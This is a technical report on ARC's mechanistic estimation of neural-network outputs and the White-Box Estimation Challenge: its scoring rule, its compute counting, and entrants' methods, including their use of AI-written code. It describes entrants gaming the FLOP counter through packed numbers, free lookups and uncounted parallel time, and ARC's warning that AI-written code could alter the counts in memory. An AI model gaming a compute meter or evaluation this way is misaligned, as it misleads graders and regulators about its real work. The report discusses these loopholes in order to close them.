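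In the first hidden layer, for example, a typical number has mean 0 and variance 2 before the ReLU. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which raises the mean to 1/√π, or about 0.56, and lowers the variance to about 0.68. These values are exact because a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is Gaussian. For a network with one hidden layer, the method's final answer is exact too. In later layers, each number is a weighted sum of n outputs that are no longer Gaussian. If n is large, the sum is still close to Gaussian, just as the total of many dice rolls is close to a bell curve, so its high-order cumulants are small and the method can ignore them.

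The maximum order K determines both accuracy and compute. At order 1, the method tracks the means and one overall figure for the variance. At order 2 it also tracks every covariance, at order 3 the three-way relationships, and so on. Based on Wu and colleagues' operation counts, for a network with width 256 and four hidden layers, order 1 takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs, order 2 as much as about 700, order 3 about 16,000 and order 4 about 3 million.

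The approximation needs a correction when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, as it does in a variance. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, but a neuron's own variance does not, so a formula that drops small terms is inaccurate in these cases. Wu and colleagues handle them separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the method's error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

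### The measured gains, and where they end

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth, their best method reaches a typical error of ε with compute proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. In a wide enough network, doubling the width therefore doubles the method's advantage. The proof assumes that ε is small (ε² has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as n grows) and replaces the ReLU with polynomials, though they believe it extends to other functions.

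The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. It sometimes matched sampling's MSE with less than a hundredth of the FLOP, a compute ratio below 1%.

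The advantage shrinks quickly with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the MSE, as a fraction of the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (d/n)ᴷ. They don't know the constant, but setting it to 1 roughly shows why depth matters so much. The second and third columns below use that value and their operation counts at order 3, and the last column gives their measurements across several orders.

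| Hidden layers (width 256) | Compute at order 3, in runs | Runs sampling needs for the conjectured error | Measured result against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | 2,100,000 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | 16,000 | 260,000 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | 32,000 | 33,000 | worse once the order reaches 4 |

Each doubling of the depth multiplies the conjectured error at order 3 by eight and doubles the compute, measured in runs. Sampling error does not grow with depth. At eight layers, the two methods perform about equally well in this calculation. Under the theory, a wider network would restore the mechanistic method's advantage, but Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit.

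Narrow networks are also difficult. When the depth is a large fraction of the width, higher-order cumulants are no longer small, and tracking more of them can make the estimate worse. In some of the narrow, deep networks, the method's MSE was more than ten times that of a single random run. Matching sampling in a network of fixed width as the tolerance becomes very small is also an open problem. ARC's principle applies to every architecture and every tolerance, so the paper confirms only part of it.

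The FLOP counts also somewhat understate the computation that the method's existing code performs. The code computes many duplicate entries in its tables of cumulants, but Wu and colleagues leave this work out of their count because a better program could avoid it. They also report running time. By that measure, the method still beats sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often loses in deeper ones, mostly because a small share of the operations runs in slow, unoptimised code. A regulator who adopted a compute ratio would have to decide whether to count the operations that a forecaster's program performs or those that an ideal version would need.

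### Random products

Results on another family of problems suggest that the principle is not special to MLPs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers averages of a product of many simple random factors. In one such problem, k random flat boundaries pass through the centre of a sphere, and the task is to estimate the fraction of the surface that lies on the chosen side of all of them. This fraction is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active. In another problem, random #3-SAT, the task is to count the ways to satisfy a random list of logical conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables.

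The method multiplies in one factor at a time. The expression would otherwise grow exponentially, so after each step the method simplifies it, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. On both problems, the method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

ARC is further behind on permanents. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum with one term for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, where each term is the product of the chosen entries. ARC's method does not yet match sampling for random tables of zeros and ones. Matching sampling was trivial for tables of 1 and −1, because the terms of the sum are uncorrelated.

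### Trained networks

None of these results covers a network that has learned to do something. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each training update as an inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case. Cumulant propagation ignores most high-order cumulants because they are small in a random network, but training can make particular ones large. ARC suspects that advice could identify these, and that the estimator could update the advice after each training step.

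ARC has come closest with an MLP that has one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and training sets only the second. The advice is a list of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial. ARC believes it can learn these during training, but it then has to add up an infinite series built from them. Brute force is enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but ARC reported only partial progress for layers that are merely large.

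Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used the simplest forms of the method to train small models to recognise handwritten digits, passing means and covariances through the layers. This shows that such estimates can be good enough to learn from, which is a weaker result than matching sampling at every budget. Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with the same compute per step. One possible reason they give is that the method's guarantees no longer hold once training has begun.

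The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with trained language models and later moved to simpler, randomly initialised networks, according to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*. In its early work on how to describe structure to an estimator, ARC has no non-trivial problem that it fully understands, and the researcher who wrote this added that continuing to find none would be "a huge red flag". ARC's executive director thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does, but he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

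Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. This creates a further, theoretical obstacle, because analysing a finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled this way. ARC proposes following the training and noting each piece of structure as it appears. In a prediction test, that would give the developer a large advantage over outsiders who have only the finished weights.

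Real inputs are also difficult to handle, because nobody has a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot, whereas Wu and colleagues could write one down for their random inputs. ARC is willing to learn about real inputs from examples, because nobody has optimised those inputs to fool an evaluator, as training might optimise a model to do. The estimator would fit a distribution to the examples and then work out mechanistically how the model behaves on it. This beats plain sampling in simple cases, such as a single Gaussian with an unknown mean, but ARC has spent very little time on harder ones.

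### Sampling as the standard for a prediction test

ARC's standard has clear advantages over a fixed percentage as a way of setting the ratio. It becomes stricter when results vary little and sampling is easy, and more lenient when they vary a lot. A regulator can't loosen it by adding questions to a test. It also doesn't change when models grow, because the formula includes the compute needed for a run.

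Anyone with a copy of the model can meet this standard by sampling, so it tests understanding only if the regulator bans sampling or requires forecasters to do better than it. A ban would need a definition of "mechanistic", which is missing. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method uses no random or pseudorandom sampling, but ARC says this isn't entirely correct. Requiring forecasters to beat sampling by some factor is easier to check, but the regulator then has to choose the factor. A small one would not be enough, because Wu and colleagues found that quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, beat ordinary sampling by a factor of up to about ten without using any knowledge of the network's structure.

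Even a forecaster that passed by a wide margin might not understand the model in Chan's sense. ARC expects that its explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A program would read them and give the developer a number. The number would be very useful to a regulator who wants to know how often a model misbehaves, but less useful as a test of the developer's own knowledge.

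The regulator would also have to trust the advice. Someone could search many versions of a network for one whose average is unusual by chance, and the advice could include a statement that this had happened, but not a proof. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check such statements. It thinks that requiring this would mean multiplying the time limit by the number of parameters, which it doesn't expect to be practical. For the 100-billion-parameter model, the permitted compute would then be 100 billion times what sampling uses.

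Grading also takes a lot of compute. To check an estimated refusal rate that is typically off by one percentage point, a judge needs a more accurate figure, say to a tenth of a point. If the true rate is near one half, that takes 250,000 answers, or 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred times what a forecaster would need to reach one-point accuracy by sampling. The judge can use fewer answers per question if the test covers many questions, because the errors in its figures tend to average out.

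The standard is also of little use for predicting a single answer. If a model answers deterministically, each prompt has exactly one answer and the variance is zero. Sampling finds that answer in a single run, so a forecaster with the same compute must make no errors to match it. In Chan's procedure, where the developer says yes or no for each test, the standard therefore works for predicting the model's overall success rate but not for predicting which tests it will pass.

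## A cap with a discount for spending less: the scoring rule of the White-Box Estimation Challenge

Any test that limits compute and rewards a forecaster for using less of it needs a rule for weighing compute against accuracy. ARC and AIcrowd chose one in 2026 for their White-Box Estimation Challenge. They also published the compute budgets and how much each operation counts against them, so anyone can work out how much compute the rule encourages entrants to use.

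### The task and the three rounds

Entrants submit a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network, of the kind Wu and colleagues studied, and estimates every neuron's average output over Gaussian inputs. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, only the last layer's estimates count towards the ranking, and the others help entrants see where their errors build up. The contest leaves out the final multiplication by weights, so each network ends with a ReLU and its average outputs are positive. ARC says this omission makes essentially no difference.

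Nobody has a formula for the true averages, so AIcrowd gets its reference answers by sampling about a billion runs per network. For 100 of the smallest networks, this takes about four hours on one graphics processor, according to AIcrowd's *Participant Guide*.

The Warm-Up opened on 28 May 2026 with networks of eight layers, each 256 neurons wide. Phase 1 followed on 18 June, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced four times as many layers, four times the compute budget and $50,000 in prizes. Phase 2 uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, offers another $100,000 and accepts submissions until 17 October. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, so the organisers chose wider and shallower networks to make methods like cumulant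 propagation more competitive.

### How many runs a budget covers

A Warm-Up network has 8 × 256 × 256 = 524,288 weights. If the multiplication and addition for each weight count as two operations, one run takes 1.05 million FLOP, and the Warm-Up budget of 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP covers about 65,000 runs. If they count as one, the budget covers about 130,000 runs.

AIcrowd has used both conventions. Its *FLOP Counting Model*, which documents the contest's counting program, flopscope, counts a multiply-add pair as one operation because processors can perform it in a single instruction. But the figures AIcrowd published alongside the 6.8 × 10¹⁰ budget fit the convention that counts the pair as two. One of its example programs, mean propagation, multiplies each weight by a mean, squares the weight, and multiplies the square by a variance. Including the additions that sum these products, that is five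 operations per weight if the pair counts as two, and three if it counts as one. The totals for the whole network are 2.6 million and 1.6 million operations, respectively. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* gives about 2.7 million, which is closer to the first total.

The Phase 1 announcement also supports the figure of 65,000 runs. It puts the entrants' budget at about 1/15,000 of the sampling budget for the reference answers, which took a billion runs, or about 15,400 times 65,000. The challenge's main page gives an earlier Warm-Up budget of 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which also covers 65,000 runs if a multiply and an add together count as one operation. AIcrowd apparently doubled the budget when it began counting them as two.

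With two operations per pair, all three rounds allow almost exactly the same number of runs.

| Round | Width × layers | Budget in FLOP | FLOP per run | Runs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-Up | 256 × 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.05 × 10⁶ | 64,850 |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 4.19 × 10⁶ | 64,850 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 2.199 × 10¹² | 3.36 × 10⁷ | 65,536 |

If AIcrowd had kept the Warm-Up's FLOP budget throughout, it would have covered only about 2,000 runs in Phase 2.

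The compute ratio is about 6.5 million per cent relative to a single run. It is about 0.0065 per cent relative to the sampling used to produce the reference answers, assuming AIcrowd used a billion runs in Phase 2 as well.

### The rule

For each network, the score is

score = MSE × max(0.1, C / B)

where C is the compute that the program used and B is the budget. AIcrowd averages the scores over all the networks, and the lowest average wins. In AIcrowd's own example, a program has an MSE of 0.000967 and uses 30% of the budget, so it scores 0.00029. With the same MSE and 10% of the budget, it would score 0.0000967. Using only 1% would earn nothing more, because the multiplier never goes below 0.1.

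If a program exceeds the budget, crashes or returns an invalid answer, the grader replaces its predictions for that network with zeros and sets the multiplier to 1, so the program gets no discount. Predicting zeros gives an MSE of about 0.83 on the Warm-Up networks, so a single overrun in a set of 100 networks adds about 0.0083 to the average score. That is about 3,000 times what plain sampling would score.

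The contest's main page set the floor at 0.5, which would have limited the discount to a factor of two. AIcrowd later lowered it to 0.1, and its *Phase 1 update* (2026) confirms that 0.1 applied in Phase 1. The Phase 2 announcement lists new networks, budgets, time limits and restrictions on code, but no change to the scoring formula, so the 0.1 floor probably still applies.

### How much compute it pays to use

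Plain sampling is a good baseline for seeing what the rule rewards. Its MSE depends on the variance of a single run, which can be estimated from AIcrowd's figures for the Warm-Up networks. Predicting zeros gives an MSE of 0.83, so the true averages have a mean square of 0.83. The organisers scale the random weights so that the outputs of individual runs have a mean square of about 1. The variance is the difference between these two mean squares, about 0.17.

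| Share of budget | Runs | MSE of sampling | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 650 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 6,500 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 32,500 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100% | 65,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

Between 10% and 100% of the budget, the error falls exactly as fast as the multiplier rises, so the score stays the same. Below 10%, using less compute only makes the estimate worse.

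This neutrality depends on using the MSE. If the organisers had instead multiplied the typical error by the share of the budget used, every sampler would have stopped at the floor, because it would have scored about three times better at 10% of the budget than at 100%. Ten times as many runs cut the typical error only by a factor of about three.

Other methods may gain more or less from extra compute. Suppose a method's MSE falls as compute to the power a, so that with a share c of the budget it is k / cᵃ, where k is the MSE with the full budget. From the floor upwards, the score is

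(k / cᵃ) × c = k × c¹⁻ᵃ

If a is greater than 1, extra compute improves the score. Suppose a = 2 and the MSE is 10⁻⁴ at 10% of the budget. Using the full budget lowers the MSE to 10⁻⁶ and improves the score from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, so the entrant should use all of it. If a is less than 1, extra compute makes the score worse. With a = 0.5 and the same starting point, using the full budget lowers the MSE only to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The score worsens from 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the entrant should stop at 10%.

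Economists call the exponent *a* the elasticity. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, notes in a discussion of performance metrics that the elasticity is constant if returns follow a power law, but that there may be no consistent relationship. An entrant whose method doesn't follow a power law can apply the test step by step, adding compute as long as another 1% cuts the MSE by more than 1%. METR also considers scores that subtract the cost from the value of the result. To use such a score here, the organisers would have had to decide how many FLOP a given level of accuracy is worth. They multiplied instead, which avoided that decision and made a 1% reduction in compute worth about as much as a 1% reduction in error at every level.

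The rule is less sensible for methods with a fixed bias, an error that more compute cannot remove. Suppose a method behaves like sampling but also has a squared bias of 10⁻⁵. With the full budget, its MSE and its score are both 1.26 × 10⁻⁵. With 10% of the budget, its MSE is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, but its score is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. Using less compute makes the MSE almost three times as large but improves the score by a factor of 3.5, so an entrant scores best by stopping at the floor and submitting the worse estimate. The discount may suit a contest about efficient algorithms, but a regulator who wants the most accurate forecast within a cap should leave it out.

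### Methods that use less than the floor

For a method whose compute use is at or above the floor, dividing its score by sampling's score gives the compute it needs as a fraction of what sampling needs to reach the same error. For example, a program that uses 30% of the Warm-Up budget and scores 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of sampling's score, needs a tenth of sampling's compute.

This relationship no longer holds below the floor, as two of AIcrowd's example programs show. Mean propagation tracks only the mean and variance of each neuron. Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of neurons vary together, much like ARC's cumulant propagation at order 2. Both programs use well under 1% of the budget.

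| Program | Share of budget | MSE | Score | Score against sampling | Compute ratio against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 0.004% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 times worse | 1.1% |
| Covariance propagation | 0.6% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 times worse | 8% |

Covariance propagation reaches its accuracy with about a twelfth of the compute that sampling needs, yet an entrant who submitted it would lose to one who simply ran the network. (The advantage of mean propagation is about ninetyfold by these figures, far less than the "~10,000x improvement" that AIcrowd claims in its description of the problem.)

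Removing the floor would not work either, because a program that predicted zeros without using any compute would then win. With the floor at 0.1, that program scores 0.083.

The size of the budget affects the ranking too. A bigger budget lets a sampler make more runs and lowers its best score, while a program already below the floor always scores a tenth of its MSE. By the figures above, covariance propagation beats sampling if the budget covers fewer than about 46,000 runs and loses if it covers more. The organisers chose a budget of 65,000 runs, but 40,000 would have been just as reasonable and would have reversed the order.

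An entrant who uses covariance propagation can spend another 9% of the budget on improving it without penalty. Spending more than that improves the score only if the MSE falls by a larger factor than the multiplier rises. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, cumulant propagation at order 3 would take about half the budget in an eight-layer network. The multiplier would then be 0.5, so the MSE would have to be less than a fifth of covariance propagation's for the score to improve.

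### What an operation costs

All of this assumes that C accurately measures the compute a program uses. Flopscope replaces NumPy, the standard Python library for calculations on arrays of numbers. When a program calls an operation, flopscope calculates how much compute to count from the sizes of the arrays, using rules that somebody has to set. It then subtracts that amount from the remaining budget, or blocks the operation if too little is left.

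Under the weights that AIcrowd documented before the contest opened, adding two numbers counts as 1 unit of compute and computing an exponential or a sine counts as 16. AIcrowd based these weights on the number of instructions that a real processor carries out. Rearranging an array counts as zero, and operations on symmetric tables count for less because many of the entries are duplicates.

AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!* explained that Phase 1 began by counting arithmetic, but not data movement, toward an entrant's compute use. Participants soon found gaps in this rule. An operation counted the same for every type of number, so a program could pack two numbers into one complex number and multiply both while being counted for only one multiplication. A program could also take results from a large precomputed table without adding to its count, because a lookup was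 treated as moving data.

AIcrowd found that many submissions had used such gaps to get artificially low counts. From 24 July, it counted arithmetic on 64-bit numbers double, multiplying two complex numbers as six operations, each copied number as one, and each number looked up or sorted as four. It then regraded the affected submissions. A contest can correct its counting rules retroactively, but a regulator would find it much more awkward to reopen an approval after an undercounted operation had helped a developer pass.

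Participants can still do some work that flopscope undercounts. A single 32-bit integer can hold 32 yes-or-no values, and one logical operation processes them all at once. A participant measured a 32-fold reduction in counted operations this way, and AIcrowd reproduced the result. AIcrowd allowed the technique because flopscope cannot distinguish a packed integer from an ordinary one, so counting all 32 values would have multiplied the count for ordinary integer work by 32. The effect on this contest is probably small, because most of the work is multiplying decimal numbers.

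The way flopscope counts compute also affects the total for running the network. A ReLU turns many of its inputs into zeros, so many of the next layer's multiplications are by zero. One participant pointed out that skipping these multiplications roughly halves the compute for a run, and suggested that flopscope leave them out automatically. AIcrowd said it would consider this. If flopscope did this, the same budget would cover about 130,000 runs, and plain sampling would score twice as well with no change to the method.

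### From a charge for unmetered work to a ban

In Phase 1, entrants could also use code that flopscope did not count. AIcrowd measured the time that a program spent outside flopscope and converted it into operations:

C = F + λR

F is the number of counted operations, R is the uncounted time in seconds, and λ is 10¹¹ FLOP per second. At this rate, 2.72 seconds of uncounted work used up the whole Phase 1 budget. Including this time in the total let people write ordinary Python while still holding them to the budget.

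The rate was roughly that of a single processor core, but a program had access to 16 virtual processors. An entrant could bundle fast compiled code and run it on many cores at once, so that the budget counted only about one core's work. In July, AIcrowd restricted entrants' code to one physical core. A participant replied that this reduced the problem without solving it, because well-optimised code on a modern core can perform 1.5 to 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second. At the upper figure, the Phase 1 budget would allow about 130,000 runs instead of 65,000.

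*Recommendation*, a post on the contest's forum, reported two problems from its authors' own experiments. In some of the top submissions, counted operations made up less than a thousandth of the compute charged. Identical code also received quite different scores at different times, because its speed depended on how busy the grading machines were. The post suggested that AIcrowd cap the uncounted time, raise λ to match the hardware, or forbid uncounted computation altogether. A higher λ would still be wrong for most operations, since their speeds differ by a factor of up to about 100.

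For Phase 2, AIcrowd requires every calculation to go through flopscope and sets λ to zero. A program may spend up to 0.4 seconds per network outside flopscope, but only on bookkeeping, such as deciding which operation to call next. AIcrowd calls this time a "plumbing allowance" and can disqualify anyone who uses it for real computation. At the old value of λ, 0.4 seconds would count as only 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or 1.8% of the Phase 2 budget.

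The new rules exclude compiled code, parallel threads and entrants' own copies of NumPy. Entrants may still include data files with precomputed results, but AIcrowd can refuse any file it does not consider genuine data.

When ARC announced the contest, it warned that the FLOP counter was "definitely hackable", for example by a program that alters the counts held in memory. It made contestants responsible for ensuring that their code didn't do this, even if an AI wrote it. In Phase 2, automated checks run on every submission, and a person reviews any cases they don't resolve. AIcrowd can enforce its rules because it has every entrant's code and runs it on its own machines. A regulator would need similar access to a developer's forecasting software, or would have to rely on the developer's own count.

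## What entrants in the challenge did with the budget

In Phase 1 of ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, where the networks had 32 layers, the best methods were mostly variations on sampling, although ARC had expected the best methods to avoid it. In Phase 2, where the networks were wider and shallower, a participant published a method that runs no sampled inputs through the network and scores more than 200 times better than plain sampling. Both phases allowed enough compute for about 65,000 runs of the network, so the difference came from the networks' shape.

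AIcrowd's grader produced the contest's official scores, but participants supplied the explanations and most other measurements themselves, and outsiders have checked few of these claims. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, compared the methods described in 67 topics on the contest's forum. In all 14 of the later topics, participants disclosed that AI models did part of the work under human direction.

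Plain sampling reaches an MSE of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ with the whole Phase 1 budget. Its score is the same number at any share of the budget from 10% upwards, so this is the figure entrants have to beat.

### Means and variances over 32 layers

Some entrants passed summary statistics through the network instead of inputs, as ARC had hoped. On the eight-layer Warm-Up networks, one such method, covariance propagation, had needed about a twelfth of the compute that sampling needs for the same error. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) reports that covariance propagation had an MSE of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ on the Phase 1 networks. Sampling reaches that error with about 500 runs, which take roughly as much compute as covariance propagation, so the advantage had disappeared. Sampling can also use the other 99% of the budget to reduce its error further,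 which covariance propagation can't do.

jamesrahenry tested other shapes of network, giving sampling twice as many runs as the network is wide. At width 64, sampling was already ahead at 24 layers. At width 1,024, it took at least 48 layers to catch up. The Phase 1 shape came out almost exactly even.

Third-order cumulants also help less in deep networks. An earlier edition of the comparison, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites one entrant's measurements of ARC's third-order program. Its gain, apparently over the second-order version, fell from 46 times at depth 4 to 1.3 times at depth 32, where the program was also unstable. skibidi toilet measured a larger gain of about nine times at depth 32, but the program needed three times the budget and was still 11 times less accurate than sampling.

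The entrant who made the first set of measurements, hyojun_kwon, traced part of the problem to the means. The error in each layer's means carries over to the next layer almost in full, so errors accumulate over 32 layers. Correcting a single layer can make the final answer worse, because errors from different layers partly cancel.

Another entrant, trim_qewas, measured how good such methods could become by giving one of them the true means and covariances at every layer. According to jamesrahenry, it then scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. That is better than any valid published Phase 1 entry but worse than the unpublished leaders. Nobody knows how to compute those true values within the budget.

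The methods that entrants built did worse than plain sampling. In *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, jamesrahenry added fitted corrections at each layer. In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, Cipo changed how cumulant propagation compresses its fourth-order statistics. This cut the final error by 48% compared with ordinary fourth-order propagation, at about 1/200 of the compute. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) trained a program on about 500,000 random networks to do the propagation. The most elaborate part of that program used 61% of its compute and contributed nothing.

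Multiplying covariance propagation's answers by 0.992 took little extra compute and cut their MSE about threefold. A second team later arrived at nearly the same constant, but nobody has derived it from the structure of the network.

### Better-chosen inputs

Most successful entrants still ran the network many times but chose the inputs more carefully. An entrant called omer_kiraz used a simple method, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, with 20,000 points from a regular lattice, and scored about twice as well as plain sampling. Doubling the number of points cut the MSE by 42% but made the score 15% worse, because the compute multiplier doubled while the error fell by less than half.

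A more effective method uses the fact that the contest's networks have no biases (constants added at each layer), so doubling the input doubles the output. An entrant therefore only has to average over the directions of the inputs, then multiply by their average length, which is a known constant.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed collection of 66,048 directions. It consists of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, together with the opposite of each one. Any two directions from different sets lie within four degrees of a right angle, so the collection covers the sphere very evenly. Averaging over it gives the exact answer for any polynomial of degree five or lower. A ReLU network is not a polynomial, but the part of its output that resembles one no longer contributes any error.

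In skye_nygaard's tests, the MSE with k of the 129 sets was roughly proportional to 1/k¹·², so doubling k cut it by a factor of about 2.3. Because the error fell faster than the compute rose, extra compute improved the score under the contest's rule, and using only 64 sets made the score 41% worse. skye_nygaard cautions that these figures come from archived runs with low-precision test weights. The exponent probably doesn't hold beyond the full 129 sets, since skibidi toilet found that doubling the collection only about halved the error.

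This approach may have little room left for improvement. A participant called kaileh57 published a proof that, for an idealised network of infinite width, no fixed collection of this size with non-negative weights could reduce the error by more than about 0.02%.

skye_nygaard also switched to a way of multiplying matrices that needs fewer multiplications. This cut compute from 99% of the budget to 64% and left the estimates essentially unchanged. The score improved by a factor of 1.54, about as much as it had from adopting the fixed directions.

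### Sorting neurons and blending methods

The fixed directions are the same for every network. Team SOX made more use of the weights by sorting the neurons in each layer into three groups. The program first makes a quick estimate of the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input to the ReLU. If the mean is more than three standard deviations below zero, the neuron is almost always off, and the program can leave it out. If the mean is more than three standard deviations above zero, the ReLU almost never changes its input, and the program can calculate the neuron's average with ordinary linear algebra. It then uses its samples on the neurons in between.

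Other teams combined this idea with the fixed directions. The team skibidi toilet first runs 1,344 of the directions through the full network and drops neurons that are active on five or fewer of them. This usually leaves 200 to 220 of the 256 neurons in a layer. Keeping all of them would lower the MSE by only 1.9% and take 45% more compute. But dropping more neurons is risky. Another entrant, ely2sh, found that raising the cut-off from 8 to 16 activations in 1,024 trial runs doubled the error and made the layers only 7% narrower.

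Blends use a propagation method to correct a sampling method. Team Puffi, for which Cipo also wrote, calculated the average outputs at the ninth layer from summary statistics and compared them with the averages from the fixed directions. The difference indicates how much error the chosen inputs have introduced. The team's program calculated what this difference would become by the last layer and subtracted three quarters of the result from the final estimate. This reduced the final error by about 18% (95% interval 8% to 26%) and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

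In *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026), the entrant radiant-allomancer combined sampling through 31 layers with a formula for the last one. The combination scored 4.98 × 10⁻⁷, only slightly better than plain sampling.

The table gives scores on the public networks. Some budget shares are approximate, calculated by dividing the score by the MSE.

| Method | MSE | Share of budget | Score | Score against plain sampling |
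|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Covariance propagation | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times worse |
| Learned propagation (Pepper) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 times worse |
| Propagation with fitted corrections (jamesrahenry) | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 30% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 times worse |
| Compressed fourth-order propagation (Cipo) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 62% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 times worse |
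| Lattice sampling (omer_kiraz) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 times better |
| Sorting neurons (Team SOX) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 times better |
| Fixed directions (skye_nygaard) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 64% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 times better |
| Fixed directions and a correction from propagation (Team Puffi) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 48% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 times better |
| Fixed directions and sorting (skibidi toilet) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 42% | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 times better |

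The best entry needs about 13% of the compute that plain sampling needs for the same error. Entrants mostly used mathematical structure that all networks of this kind share. Sorting depends on the particular network, but skibidi toilet identifies the inactive neurons by running that network. A forecaster could reach such a score without being able to explain anything about one network's weights. Adding biases to the network would break the exact separation of length and direction.

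### Wider networks in Phase 2

Wu and colleagues' conjecture explains why the change of shape helped. At order 3, the conjectured error is proportional to the cube of the depth-to-width ratio. That ratio fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, so the conjectured error is 512 times smaller.

The results so far fit this reasoning. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes the work of a one-person team that ranked tenth of 139 on 10 September. Even ARC's covariance propagation example, which had lost badly in Phase 1, scored about three times better than sampling. Third-order propagation looked likely to do much better still, but the version in Wu and colleagues' paper would have needed 3.7 times the budget.

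A full table of third-order cumulants for 1,024 neurons has about a billion entries, but the next ReLU needs only one number for each neuron and one for each ordered pair. 504aldo reorganised the calculation around these numbers, which cut the compute to half the budget, with an MSE of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. 504aldo then halved the error by adding an approximate fourth-order term, which is roughly proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. 504aldo fitted the constants on eight public networks and does not know why the relationship holds. Compressing the information from earlier layers and multiplying matrices more efficiently halved the compute again.

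The final version has an MSE of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ and uses 25% of the budget. Its score is 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for sampling, so it needs less than 0.5% of sampling's compute for the same accuracy. It has the strongest published result in the contest among methods that work from the network's structure, although it includes a fitted rule that its author cannot explain.

Readers can still infer little about an entrant from a high score. 504aldo released the code for anyone to use, and another participant counted 13 exact copies submitted from other accounts. Someone else changed one constant that controls the matrix multiplication, improved the score by 3.5% and rose 14 places. 504aldo says that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote every line of the estimator in sessions 504aldo directed.

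On 10 September, the leaders were doing about twice as well again, with an MSE between 1.7 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ using around 15% of the budget. They had not published their methods, and 504aldo concluded that no compression of the published method could match them.

### Top scores without an explanation

Teams competing for a score prize have good reason to keep their methods secret. One Phase 1 entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had scored better than the entrant's own. Almost none of those 864 had a public description, so the published methods may not be typical of the best ones.

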